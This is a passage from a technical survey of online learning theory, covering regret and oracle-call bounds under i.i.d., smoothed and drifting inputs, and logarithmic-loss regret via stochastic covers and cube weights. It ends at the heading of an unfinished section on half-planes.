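The lower bound does not apply to the hybrid setting because the adversary there has much less control over the experts' losses. In binary classification, x_t divides the hypotheses into those that predict 0 and those that predict 1, and the label determines which group is wrong. An adversary that chooses the inputs can choose this division, but when the inputs are drawn from D, it chooses only which group is wrong. The learner can then sample from D to generate typical future divisions.

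The difference in computation is large. For a class of N hypotheses, T·rad_T(H) is at most √((T ln N)/2), the same bound as for exponential weights. With N = 10^24, a learner that can sample from D reduces its expected average regret to 0.1 within about 2,800 rounds. This takes about 5,500 oracle calls and 4 million imagined inputs, whereas √N is 10^12.

Imagined futures can work against adversarial inputs if the learner finds a distribution that is nearly as bad for it as the worst possible inputs. In 2012, Rakhlin and colleagues showed that such distributions exist for several linear problems, and used them to derive perturbed-leader algorithms. These algorithms add random noise to past losses, and the noise serves as an imagined future. For N experts with unrestricted losses, this gives regret of order √(T log N), but the learner has to draw separate noise for every expert, so its running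 time still grows with N. For thresholds no suitable distribution exists, because the Rademacher sum is at most of order √T under every D, while bisection forces regret of T/2.

### How many calls adversarial inputs require

When inputs are adversarial and the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a learner that accesses the class only through an oracle can succeed, but with higher regret and many oracle calls. Earlier work had shown that its regret is at least of order √(T · 2^Ldim), compared with √(T · Ldim) for a learner without this restriction. The known algorithms nearly matched the lower bound's dependence on T, but their number of oracle calls was T raised to a power that grew exponentially with the Littlestone dimension.

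*Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) reduced this to order T^(d+1), where d is the VC dimension. It also uses a weaker oracle, which reports only whether some hypothesis fits every label in a dataset. Its algorithm builds on the method of Ben-David and colleagues, which runs exponential weights over many simulated label sequences. Most of these sequences match no hypothesis in the class. The new algorithm uses the oracle to discard them as they arise, and by Sauer's lemma at most order t^d sequences remain after t rounds.

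A learner can also make fewer calls if it accepts more regret. For any c between 0 and 1, Attias and colleagues achieve regret of order T^(1−c/2) with order T^(1+cd) calls, ignoring logarithms and the regret's dependence on the class. For example, when d = 1 and c = 1/2, the regret is of order T^(3/4) and the number of calls is of order T^(3/2).

They also proved a lower bound that holds even for learners with the full ERM oracle and for classes of Littlestone dimension 1. If the total number of calls Q grows more slowly than √T, the expected regret is at least of order T/Q. A learner with a fixed number of calls therefore has regret proportional to T. A wide gap remains between this bound and the T^(d+1) calls their algorithm makes. For d = 1 and T = 10,000, the algorithm makes on the order of 10^8 calls, compared with 20,000 for a learner that faces i.i.d. inputs and can sample from D.

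## 2011 to 2026: inputs that are only partly random or that drift

Bisection works only if the adversary can place its inputs very precisely. After 20 rounds, the interval of thresholds that fit all the labels has length 2^(−20), about one millionth, and the next input has to be its midpoint. In 2011, Rakhlin and colleagues asked what happens if random noise shifts each input slightly after the adversary has chosen it. With uniform noise of width γ and adversarial labels, they proved that the optimal regret for thresholds is at most

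2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

For T = 10,000 and γ = 0.01 this is about 912, compared with the 5,000 that bisection forces without noise.

The proof divides [0,1] into bins of small width w. Wherever the adversary aims, the noisy input falls into the same bin as a given earlier input with probability at most w/γ, so the probability that any two of the T inputs share a bin is at most T²w/(2γ). If no two inputs share a bin, there is a bin edge between each pair of neighbouring inputs, and thresholds placed at the bin edges produce every label pattern that any threshold can produce on those inputs.

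Rakhlin and colleagues remark that exponential weights on these thresholds would also work. With bins of width w = γ/T³, inputs that share a bin add at most 1/2 to the expected regret, so the total bound is about √((T/2) ln(T³/γ)) + 1/2. For T = 10,000, this is about 402 for noise of width γ = 0.01, about 456 for γ = 10^(−6), and about 3,400 for γ = 10^(−1000).

### Smoothed adversaries

Later work replaced added noise with a more general restriction. In each round, a smoothed adversary chooses an input distribution D_t, which may depend on the history so far but must have density at most 1/σ relative to a fixed base measure μ. An event with probability p under μ therefore has probability at most p/σ under D_t.

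If σ = 1, every D_t must equal μ, and the problem reduces to the hybrid setting. As σ approaches 0, the adversary becomes free to choose any input. If μ is uniform on [0,1] and σ = 0.1, the adversary can restrict the input to any tenth of the interval and switch to another tenth in the next round. Uniform noise of width γ corresponds to σ of about γ.

An oblivious smoothed adversary fixes all its distributions in advance. The inputs are then independent, though not identically distributed, and the standard VC arguments still apply. An adaptive adversary can make each input depend on earlier inputs and predictions. Before 2021, the regret bounds for this case depended on a complexity measure that can be infinite for classes of small VC dimension. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, removed this limitation with a coupling argument, which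 constructs the adversary's inputs and a set of i.i.d. inputs together.

### The coupling argument

Let p_t be the density of D_t relative to μ. One round of the construction has three steps:

1. Draw k independent samples from μ.
2. Accept each sample z with probability σ·p_t(z), which is at most 1 because the adversary is smoothed.
3. If any samples were accepted, choose x_t at random from among them. Otherwise, draw x_t separately from D_t.

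The acceptance probability is proportional to the density, so an accepted sample has distribution D_t, and x_t has distribution D_t in either case. Each sample is accepted with probability σ, because p_t averages to 1 under μ. Therefore x_t is one of the k samples except with probability (1 − σ)^k, which is about 0.00003 for σ = 0.1 and k = 100.

Haghtalab and colleagues first build the coupling for distributions that are uniform on a set of measure at least σ, then extend it to all smoothed distributions by writing each one as a mixture of these uniform distributions.

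The samples in each round are fresh, and the adversary's choice affects only which of them are accepted, so all kT samples are i.i.d. from μ even though the adversary adapts. The chance that some input is missing from this pool is at most T(1 − σ)^k. For T = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.27 with k = 100 but only 0.000007 with k = 200. An adaptive smoothed adversary can therefore do little more than select T inputs from an i.i.d. sample of size kT.

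### Regret when the learner knows the base measure

A learner that knows μ can choose a finite cover G of H before play begins. Each hypothesis in H has a counterpart in G, and the two disagree with probability at most ε under μ. G needs at most (41/ε)^d members. The learner runs exponential weights on G. As in the analysis of EStochAd, its regret has two parts: the regret against G and the number of inputs on which a hypothesis disagrees with its counterpart.

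The coupling bounds the second part. Adding inputs can never reduce the number of disagreements, so the number on x_1, …, x_T is at most the number in the whole pool. Since the pool is i.i.d., VC theory applies to all hypotheses at once. With k of order (log T)/σ and ε of order dσ/T, up to logarithmic factors, the number of disagreements is only logarithmic in T. The regret is of order

√(dT ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

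up to log-log factors. Because σ appears only inside the logarithm, reducing it from 0.1 to one millionth raises the leading term for thresholds by about 41 per cent when T = 10,000.

Some dependence on σ is unavoidable. For thresholds, let μ be uniform and divide [0,1] into 1/σ cells of length σ. The adversary can draw inputs uniformly from any cell, because that distribution meets the density limit. It can therefore bisect the set of cells in about log₂(1/σ) steps. In each step it stays in one cell for many rounds and picks each label by a coin flip, then moves to the half of the remaining cells where the thresholds agree with the majority of those labels.

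In a step of n rounds, the learner makes n/2 mistakes on average, but a threshold that predicts the majority label makes about √(n/(2π)) fewer. For σ = 0.001 and T = 10,000, nine steps fit, and the regret is about 120. Haghtalab and colleagues combine d copies of this construction to prove a regret lower bound of order √(dT log(1/(dσ))).

### Optimisation oracles and the cost of small σ

Exponential weights on a cover is slow, so researchers next asked whether an optimisation oracle could help. The relaxation method for i.i.d. inputs simulates future inputs by sampling from D, but a smoothed adversary has not yet chosen its future distributions, so the learner cannot sample from them. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) starts with an easier problem, in which the learner is given K candidate inputs for each round in advance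 and knows that the real input will be one of them. The paper shows that the unused candidates increase regret only by a limited amount, and it obtains regret of order √(dTK), up to logarithmic factors, with two oracle calls per round.

Against a smoothed adversary, the learner can generate the candidates itself. By the coupling argument, about 1/σ samples from μ per round are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, so the regret is of order √(dT/σ). For binary classes, Haghtalab and colleagues improve this to order √(dT/√σ) with a perturbed-leader algorithm that makes one oracle call per round. The algorithm adds a Poisson-distributed number of randomly labelled samples from μ to the past data. The Poisson distribution makes the sample counts in different parts of the input space independent, which helps to show that the predictions change little between rounds.

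Block and colleagues found oracle-efficient algorithms for smoothed adversaries at the same time, in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, these algorithms have regret of order √(dT/σ) for binary classes.

All these bounds grow with a power of 1/σ, whereas the bound for exponential weights on a cover grows only logarithmically in 1/σ. Part of this gap is unavoidable for fast algorithms. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that any algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than √(d/σ), counting each oracle call as one step, has worst-case regret at least of order √(T·√(d/σ)). This lower bound depends on σ in the same way as their best upper bound. It does not rule out a slower algorithm with smaller regret, but they also showed that the two kinds of algorithm they use cannot do better than order √(dT/√σ).

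### When the learner does not know the base measure

A learner that does not know μ cannot choose a cover in advance or generate realistic candidates, and the logarithmic dependence on σ is lost.

Bisection with coins flipped in advance shows why. The adversary knows the first 1,000 midpoints before play begins, so μ can be uniform on them, and an input placed exactly on one of them satisfies the density limit with σ = 0.001. The adversary shows each point for ten rounds, so it can take 1,000 steps of bisection instead of nine.

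Each label is still a fair coin flip as far as the learner can tell, and for T = 10,000 the expected regret is about 1,230. A learner that knew μ would know the 1,000 points and could run exponential weights on the 1,001 thresholds that label them differently, with expected regret of at most 186.

Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, gives a lower bound of order √(dT/σ) for small σ, which holds even if some hypothesis fits every label. In each stage, the adversary gives an unseen region probability q and puts the remaining probability on inputs like those already seen. Each region needs base measure of only qσ, so about 1/(qσ) of them fit. The adversary must keep using each region for about 1/q rounds before the learner is likely to see an input from it. When d = 1, choosing q of order 1/√(σT) makes the stages fill the T rounds, and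 the learner has to guess in about √(T/σ) regions.

Blanchard also gives a simple algorithm, Cover, which works like EStochAd but with epochs of equal length. Epochs that double in length would be risky here because the last one covers about half the game, and the adversary could change its distribution just after that epoch begins.

The number of epochs, K, involves a trade-off:

- Restarting exponential weights K times costs regret of order √(dKT).
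- In some epochs, past inputs represent the new ones badly. Blanchard proves that, up to logarithmic factors, at most 1/(qσ) epochs can contain many inputs for which two hypotheses agree on the past but disagree with probability q or more. Each such epoch costs about qT/K, so together they cost about T/(Kσ).

The two sources of regret are equal when K is about (T/d)^(1/3)·σ^(−2/3), which gives total regret of order (dT²/σ)^(1/3). With d = 1, σ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, this is 100 epochs and regret of about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

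Blanchard's main algorithm, R-Cover, applies the idea recursively to reach regret of order √(dT/σ), or about 316 in the same example. It repeatedly halves the game, down to very short intervals. For the second half of each interval, it starts a copy of itself for every way a hypothesis could have labelled the inputs from the first half, and combines the copies with a version of exponential weights. The regret of this version depends on how much the copies' losses differ from the learner's, so it adds little regret in intervals where the past inputs already determine most predictions.

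R-Cover works without knowledge of μ or σ, and its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. But these factors are large. The regret bound includes ln^(5/2) T, which is about 257 for T = 10,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for that T when σ = 0.1. The algorithm also has to track up to about T^d labellings for a single interval.

### One oracle call per round without the base measure

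An efficient method for the same problem followed in October 2026. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, use a perturbed leader that attaches its noise to the inputs already seen, so it needs no samples from μ. In each round, the learner draws a fresh Gaussian weight for every past input. It then asks the oracle for the hypothesis that minimises past loss plus the weighted sum of its predictions. The expected regret is at most of order

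d·√(T/σ)·log²(2T/σ).

The learner doesn't need to know μ, σ or T. Apart from logarithms, its bound exceeds the best possible by a factor of √d.

The proof compares this learner with exponential weights on a cover, perturbed by the same noise. The cover appears only in the analysis, so the learner never has to construct it.

1. On the past inputs, the two methods make similar predictions when averaged over the noise. The sum of their squared differences is at most of order d², up to logarithms.
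2. A "surprise lemma" carries this over to new inputs. If a function is fixed before x_t arrives and is small on the past inputs, a smoothed adversary cannot often find inputs where it is large. Over T rounds, the predictions of the two methods differ by at most order d√(T/σ) in total.
3. The perturbed exponential weights has regret of order √(dT/σ). Its learning rate is too high for the usual analysis, but the Gaussian noise keeps its predictions stable.

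The extra √d comes from the comparison in the first two steps. If some hypothesis fits every label, a different bound removes it.

Voitovych and colleagues report that by August they had used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a bound of order T^(3/4)·d^(1/4)/√σ. On September 6, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the change to Gaussian noise, and they completed the proof with its help.

The table compares the regret rates for d = 1 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors.

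| σ | Known μ, exponential weights: √(T ln(1/σ)) | Known μ, optimisation oracle: √(T/√σ) | Unknown μ, with or without an oracle: √(T/σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 152 | 178 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 215 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 303 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

### The weakest condition that still permits learning

A density limit is sufficient but not necessary for learning. In *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) consider an adversary that must choose each D_t from some family of distributions, and ask which families allow a learner to succeed on every class of finite VC dimension.

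The answer is a condition called generalised smoothness, which requires a single base measure μ such that events with small probability under μ have uniformly small probability under every distribution in the family. In symbols, D(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A)) for every event A and every D in the family, where ρ(p) goes to zero as p does. Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(p) = p/σ.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose it fails. Then for some ε > 0 there are infinitely many disjoint regions, each of which has probability at least ε under some distribution in the family. Blanchard and colleagues index these regions by the rational numbers and define a class of thresholds on the indices. The adversary can place the input in any region it chooses in a fraction ε of the rounds, so it can bisect the rationals. This forces the learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to εT, even though some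 threshold fits every label.

The problem can therefore be unlearnable even when the adversary's options are easy to describe. Suppose the adversary chooses from the uniform distributions on the intervals [1/2, 1], [1/4, 1/2], [1/8, 1/4] and so on. Each distribution is simple and the list is countable, but there are infinitely many intervals and each has probability 1 under its own distribution, so some class of VC dimension 1 is not learnable.

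The number of such regions also determines how much knowing the family helps. Let N(ε) be the largest number of disjoint regions that can each receive probability at least ε. A learner that knows the family can achieve regret of order √(dT ln(T·N(ε))) + εT for any ε. A learner that doesn't know the family can still use R-Cover, but its regret bound grows with a power of N(ε) instead of its logarithm.

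For example, take all distributions on [0,1] that give every set of length ℓ probability at most √ℓ. Some of them have unbounded density, such as 1/(2√x), so no σ > 0 works for the whole family. A region with probability ε must have length at least ε², so N(ε) is at most 1/ε². With ε = 1/√T, the known-family bound is of order √(dT log T), almost the same as for i.i.d. inputs. For fixed d, the bound for R-Cover is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

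### Input distributions that change over time

Some departures from independence do not worsen the regret bound. The 2026 covers of Wu and Szpankowski require only that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Drawing customers from a finite population without replacement satisfies this condition, although each draw depends on the earlier ones. The regret bound of order √(dT log T) therefore also holds for such draws.

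Changes in the distribution itself do increase regret. Suppose the game has K phases and the inputs are i.i.d. within each. A learner that knew when each phase began could restart EStochAd at those times. Phase k, of length T_k, would then contribute regret of order √(T_k·d log T). The total would be at most of order √(KdT log T), and it is largest when the phases are equally long.

*Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) achieves the same order for a learner that knows neither the distributions nor when they change. At most K different distributions may occur, but there is no limit on how often the process switches between them. The dependence on K is necessary when the learner does not know the distributions. The bisection with 1,000 points is an example with K = 1,000, and the same strategy with K points forces regret of about √(KT/(2π)).

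The same rate also follows from smoothness. If the K distributions are fixed in advance, let μ be their average. Each distribution gives any event at most K times its probability under μ, so the adversary is smoothed with σ = 1/K. R-Cover then has regret of order √(dKT), and the Gaussian perturbed leader has regret of order d√(KT), both up to logarithms. The perturbed leader needs only one oracle call per round. Buzaglo and Hazan note that the 2024 oracle-efficient work of Wu and colleagues also covers shifting distributions.

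The number of distributions, K, is a poor measure of gradual drift. If the inputs are uniform on an interval of length 0.1 that slides slowly across [0,1], every round may have a different distribution, so K = T and the bound in terms of K is useless. But each distribution has density at most 10 relative to the uniform distribution on [0,1], so σ = 0.1 throughout.

Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues (2022), in *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, measure the size of the changes instead. In their stochastically extended adversarial model, the adversary chooses a distribution over convex loss functions in each round, and the round's loss is a random draw from it. When the expected losses are smooth functions of the learner's parameters, the two main terms in the regret are the square root of the total variance of the loss gradients and the square root of the total drift.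 The drift in a round is the squared change in the expected gradient since the previous round. If the distribution never changes, only the variance term remains.

The hybrid setting with linear predictors and a convex loss fits this model, with variance from the random inputs and drift from changes in the labelling function. If the adversary changes the labelling function substantially in every round, the total drift is proportional to T and the regret bound returns to order √T, as for arbitrary convex losses.

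## 2022 to 2026: labels chosen after all inputs are seen, and logarithmic regret

EStochAd's regret bound, of order √(dT log T), holds even against an adversary that sees all T inputs before it chooses any label. In 2022, Wu and colleagues built a general theory around this adversary. They define the expected worst-case regret of a class H as

inf over strategies, sup over D, E_(x_1,…,x_T) sup over y_1,…,y_T [ Σ_t ℓ(p_t, y_t) − inf over h in H of Σ_t ℓ(h(x_t), y_t) ],

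where p_t is the learner's prediction in round t, a number between 0 and 1.

The learner chooses a strategy before D is fixed, so one strategy must work for every input distribution. The supremum over labels is taken inside the average over inputs, so each label may depend on the whole input sequence. The predictions are deterministic, so the adversary can also calculate them in advance.

Coin-flip labels force regret of order √T under absolute loss, even for thresholds. Some other losses allow much smaller regret. Logarithmic loss, for example, allows regret proportional to log T, even against this adversary.

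### Logarithmic loss and two-level models

Under logarithmic loss, or log loss, the learner forecasts a probability p that the label is 1. Its loss is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. A forecast of 1/2 always gives a loss of 0.69. A forecast of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 if the label is 1 and 4.6 if it is 0. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 gives an infinite loss if it is wrong.

The learner's total loss is −ln of the probability that its forecasts jointly assign to the label sequence. In base 2, this loss is the number of bits needed to compress the labels using the forecasts, and regret is the number of extra bits compared with the best model in the class.

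A binary hypothesis makes a poor forecaster, since one mistake costs it infinity. Bhatt and Kim (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information*, therefore studied two-level models,

f(x) = a + (b − a)h(x),

where h is a binary hypothesis and a and b lie between 0 and 1. The hypothesis divides the inputs into two groups, and the label is 1 with probability a in one group and b in the other. In the phone example, h might divide customers by salary, with 5 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other buying the phone.

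### How a cover becomes a regret bound

With high probability, a stochastic sequential cover G of a binary class reproduces every hypothesis on the sampled inputs. If this fails with probability at most 1/T, running exponential weights on G gives expected worst-case regret of at most √((T/2) ln|G|) + 1 under absolute loss.

For log loss, the learner can start with equal weights on a finite family G of forecasters. In each round, it predicts the weighted average of their forecasts, then multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the actual label. This is exponential weights with learning rate 1, because exp(−loss) is that probability. The probability the learner assigns to the whole label sequence is the average of the probabilities the forecasters assign to it, which is at least 1/|G| times the largest of them. Taking logarithms shows that the regret against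 the best forecaster is at most ln|G|.

The bound for absolute loss is larger because, in the earlier proof for exponential weights, every round added up to η²/8 to the exponent. This produced the term ηT/8 and forced the learner to use a small η. Under log loss, the learner's exp(−loss) exactly equals the average of exp(−loss) over the forecasters, so nothing is added to the exponent. Squared loss and other "mixable" losses have a similar property, and Wu and colleagues bound the regret for these losses by a constant times ln|G|, plus small terms.

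To compete with two-level models, the learner combines each member of the cover with T possible values for a and T for b. This adds 2 ln T to the logarithm of the family's size, and for any model f, some forecaster g in the family is then within α = 1/T of f in every round. But g's loss can still be infinite when f's is finite, for example if g is 0, f is 0.0001 and the label is 1. Replacing g by (g + α)/(1 + 2α) prevents this. The new forecast gives each label at least 1/(1 + 2α) times the probability that f gives it, so its loss exceeds f's by at most 2α per round and at most 2 in total.

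The cover fails with probability 1/T. Wu and colleagues add a forecaster that always predicts 1/2, which keeps the learner's total loss of order T even when the cover fails. Failures therefore add only about 1 to the expected regret. For two-level models, the regret is at most about ln|G| + 2 ln T + 3. Reducing ln|G| lowers this bound by the same amount, whereas the bound for absolute loss depends only on the square root of ln|G|.

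### Labels from a model and labels from an adversary

Bhatt and Kim assumed that some model in the class generates the labels. For a learner that does not know D, they gave an explicit method with expected regret of order √(dT) · log T. If the learner knows D or receives all inputs in advance, the regret falls to order d log T. They also proved a lower bound of about d + log T. They interpreted earlier non-constructive work as implying that order d log T was possible without knowing D, and posed finding an explicit method that achieves it as an open problem. According to Wu and Szpankowski, nobody had previously established that rate for unknown D, even when a model generates the labels.

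Like Lazaric and Munos, Bhatt and Kim approximate hypotheses using past inputs. This causes the grid error of Lazaric and Munos and the √T in the bound of Bhatt and Kim, whose analysis allows the approximation to be wrong on the order of √T new inputs. Wu and colleagues doubt that any epoch-based method can reach log T regret, because restarting in each of about log₂ T epochs adds a logarithmic factor.

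Under log loss, allowing adversarial labels can increase regret substantially. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the class of all models whose forecasts lie between 1/2 − 1/√T and 1/2 + 1/√T, inclusive, at each input. If the labels come from one of these models, a learner that always predicts 1/2 has expected regret of at most about 2, however long the game lasts. But if the inputs are all distinct and an adversary chooses the labels, some model assigns probability 1/2 + 1/√T to the actual label in every round. The same learner's regret is then T ln(1 + 2/√T), which is 198 for T = 10,000, and no learner can guarantee less. Under absolute loss, by contrast, replacing coin-flip labels with adversarial ones at most doubles the optimal regret.

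### The 2022 cover: listing the mistakes of one predictor

Wu and colleagues build a cover for a general class of VC dimension d, starting from the 1994 predictor of Haussler and colleagues. If a hypothesis in the class supplies the labels, this predictor errs in round t with probability at most d/t, so it makes about d ln T mistakes on average over T rounds.

For each set I of rounds, the cover contains a rule g_I that runs the predictor with g_I's own past outputs as the labels and reverses the predictor's prediction in the rounds in I. If I is the set of rounds in which the predictor would err on the labels of h, each reversal corrects one mistake, so g_I reproduces h exactly. Ben-David and colleagues used the same idea for adversarial inputs. If the predictor makes at most m mistakes on every hypothesis, the cover needs only the sets I with at most m rounds, and there are at most T^(m+1)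 of them.

The average number of mistakes is not enough to choose m, because the cover has to work for all hypotheses on the same input sequence. The mistakes also depend on each other, so standard concentration bounds do not apply directly. Wu and colleagues fix the set of inputs and reveal their random order backwards, starting with the last. The predictor ignores the order of its past examples. Whatever the later inputs were, the chance of a mistake in round t is therefore still at most d/t. A martingale bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor makes at most 5d ln T + ln(1/δ) mistakes on every hypothesis. The cover has log-size

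ln|G| ≤ 5d ln² T + ln T · ln(1/δ) + ln T.

The bound contains two logarithms because the predictor makes order d log T mistakes, and specifying the round of each mistake contributes another factor of ln T. A better predictor would not help in general, because even for thresholds, every predictor makes order log T mistakes in expectation for some distribution and some threshold.

### Classes that allow equal splitting

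For some classes, Wu and colleagues avoid listing the mistakes. They start with 2^M rules and decide the rules' predictions as the inputs arrive. After each input, they group together the rules that have predicted the same labels so far. If every hypothesis consistent with a group's predictions gives the next input the same label, all rules in the group predict that label. Otherwise, half of them predict 0 and half predict 1.

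A hypothesis still has a matching rule at the end if its group has been halved at most M times. For thresholds, a halving occurs only if x_t is the closest of the first t inputs to the true threshold on either side, which has probability at most 2/t. The number of halvings is therefore of order log T, and so is the logarithm of the cover's size.

The star number s generalises the 2 in this argument. It is the largest number of inputs for which there is some hypothesis h such that changing h's label on any one of them, while keeping the rest, produces a pattern in the class. Any class with a finite star number has a cover whose log-size is of order s log T.

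Many simple classes have an infinite star number. Intervals on a line do, because a short interval can contain any one input and exclude the others. But once an interval is known to contain a particular point, its two ends behave like separate thresholds. Wu and colleagues use this to define the Star-Littlestone dimension, which combines star numbers with mistake trees, and obtain covers with log-size of order log T for intervals. Combining k such covers, one per coordinate, gives a cover for boxes in k dimensions.

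Bounds that require a finite star number still did not cover half-planes. If the inputs lie on a circle, a half-plane can separate any one of them from the rest, so the star number is again infinite. Wu and colleagues left open whether every class of finite VC dimension has a cover whose log-size is of order log T, and named linear classifiers in two or more dimensions as a hard case.

### Cube weights

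In 2026, Wu and Szpankowski proved that every such class has one. They still split the rules at each input, but unequally. Their paper credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the key argument, including the weights that determine the split. They posed the problem, directed the search and checked the proofs.

The simplest class that requires unequal splitting contains the all-zero function and every function that equals 1 at exactly one point. Its VC dimension is 1. As long as a hypothesis has produced only zeros, its next label could be 0 or 1, so equal splitting halves the all-zero group in every round and leaves it with 2^(−T) of the rules after T rounds.

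Let C be the set of label patterns the class can produce on the first t inputs. For a pattern v in C, call a set S of inputs free if C contains every pattern obtained from v by reversing the labels of any subset of S. The cube weight W(v) is the number of free sets, including the empty one. The patterns obtained from a free set form the corners of a cube. The class shatters every free set, so none has more than d inputs.

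When an input arrives, each possible extension of the current pattern receives a share of the rules in proportion to its weight. In the example, the all-zero pattern on t inputs has weight t + 1: the empty set is free, and so is each single input. A pattern with one 1 has weight 2, because the only label one can reverse is the 1 itself. Along the all-zero path, the label 0 in round t therefore receives a share

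(t + 1)/((t + 1) + 2) = (t + 1)/(t + 3).

Multiplying over all rounds gives a final share of 6/((T + 2)(T + 3)). For T = 10,000, its negative logarithm is 16.6, compared with 6,931 under equal splitting. The negative logarithm also stays small for the other patterns. The pattern whose only 1 comes in round t has share 12/((t + 1)(t + 2)(t + 3)), so its negative logarithm is at most about 25.

| Pattern on three inputs | Cube weight | Share with cube weights | Share with equal splitting |
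|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| 001 | 2 | 1/10 | 1/8 |
| 010 | 2 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Why the VC dimension limits the cost of splitting

For a pattern on t inputs, let R_t be the total weight of the possible extensions of its first t − 1 labels, divided by the weight of those t − 1 labels before the new input. The pattern's share in round t is its new weight divided by the product of R_t and its old weight. Multiplying these shares cancels the intermediate weights. Since the final weight is at least 1, the negative logarithm of the pattern's final share is at most Σ_t ln R_t.

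A single R_t can be as large as 4, but few inputs can make it large. Take any pattern v on t inputs, and let R_j be the ratio that would result if input j had come last. The coordinate-deletion inequality states that

Σ_j max(R_j − 1, 0) ≤ 6d.

The proof compares the free sets before and after deleting input j.

1. If reversing the label of j gives a pattern outside C, then v is the only extension. Every free set of v remains free after the deletion, so R_j ≤ 1.
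2. Otherwise there are two extensions, v and its reversal v′. Let u be the pattern left after the deletion, and let B_j be the number of free sets of v that contain j.
3. Consider a set S that does not contain j. If S is free for both v and v′, it contributes 4 to W(v) + W(v′): S itself counts once for each pattern, and so does S together with j. It contributes 1 to W(u) and 1 to B_j.
4. If S is free for only one of v and v′, it contributes 1 to W(v) + W(v′) and 1 to W(u). Adding up all sets gives W(v) + W(v′) ≤ W(u) + 3B_j.
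5. Each free set of u accounts for at most two free sets of v, so W(v) ≤ 2W(u). Hence R_j − 1 ≤ 3B_j/W(u) ≤ 6B_j/W(v).
6. Summing B_j over all j counts each free set of v once for every input it contains. No free set has more than d inputs, so the sum is at most d·W(v), which proves the inequality.

For the all-zero pattern in the example, every R_j equals (t + 3)/t. The sum is exactly 3, within the limit of 6.

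### From random order to a finite cover

Given the set of T sampled inputs, every order is equally likely. Wu and Szpankowski again reveal the inputs from last to first. Once the inputs after round t are known, each of the remaining t inputs is equally likely to be the one in round t. By the deletion inequality, the average of max(R_t, 1) is then at most 1 + 6d/t.

Multiplying over the rounds shows that the average of 1/share for any one pattern is at most exp(6d·H_T), where H_T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T. If the class can produce at most N_T patterns on T inputs, the sum of 1/share over all of them has an average of at most N_T · exp(6d·H_T). Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, a cost of at most

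L = 6d·H_T + ln N_T + ln(1/δ)

for every pattern at once. By Sauer's lemma, L is of order d log T for δ = 1/T.

The last step turns shares into a fixed list of rules, using a construction similar to arithmetic coding in data compression. The interval from 0 to 1 represents all the rules. Each new input divides every current interval between the labels 0 and 1 in proportion to their shares. A fixed number u between 0 and 1 defines a rule that always predicts the label whose interval contains u. In the three-input example, the pattern 001 ends with the interval from 0.2 to 0.3, so u = 1/4 gives the predictions 0, 0 and 1.

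Every pattern with cost at most L ends with an interval of length at least e^(−L). A grid of about 2e^L evenly spaced values of u has at least one value in each such interval, so the corresponding rules form a cover. The grid does not depend on D or on the inputs, and its log-size is at most L + ln 3.

### Logarithmic regret for every VC class

With this cover, the log-loss regret for two-level models is of order (d + 1) log T. Wu and Szpankowski also give a direct method that avoids the cover and has a slightly better bound,

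6d·H_T + ln N_T + 2 ln(T + 1).

The learner maintains a weight for each label pattern on the inputs seen so far. Each pattern divides these inputs into two groups, and within each group the learner estimates the probability of a 1 as (1 + number of ones)/(2 + number of inputs). It then averages these estimates over the patterns, with weights based on the cube shares and on how well each pattern has predicted so far. The term 2 ln(T + 1) accounts for the added loss from estimating the two levels a and b.

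For half-planes (d = 3) and T = 10,000, this bound is about 213, compared with about 1,390 using the general 2022 cover. A learner that always predicts 1/2 could have regret of up to 6,931.

| Result for two-level models | Knowledge of inputs | Source of labels | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and Kim | D known, or all inputs given in advance | a model in the class | d log T |
| Bhatt and Kim | D unknown | a model in the class | √(dT) · log T |
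| Wu and colleagues | D unknown | adversary that sees all inputs | (d + 1) log² T |
| Wu and Szpankowski | D unknown | adversary that sees all inputs | (d + 1) log T |

The logarithm is necessary for some classes. On any inputs, a learner's forecasts assign a probability to each of the 2^T label sequences, and these probabilities sum to 1. If the class can produce N patterns on those inputs, at least one pattern has probability at most 1/N. The adversary can choose that pattern as the labels, which makes the learner's loss at least ln N. The hypothesis that fits the pattern, with levels 0 and 1, has zero loss, so the regret is also at least ln N.

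For functions that equal 1 on at most d points, the size of a cover therefore measures difficulty much better under log loss than under absolute loss. With d = 10, T = 10,000 and a continuous D, the regret is at least 77 under log loss and at most 10 under absolute loss. The upper bound for log loss is about 683, so the two log-loss bounds differ by a large constant factor.

Wu and colleagues had already found that random inputs cannot make learning with log loss much easier than a worst-case list known in advance. If D is uniform on the n inputs of such a list, all n very probably appear within about n ln n rounds, and the extra rounds cannot reduce the optimal regret. So the expected worst-case regret over T rounds is nearly as large as the regret on the worst known list of length T/ln T.

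### A polynomial-time method for half-planes

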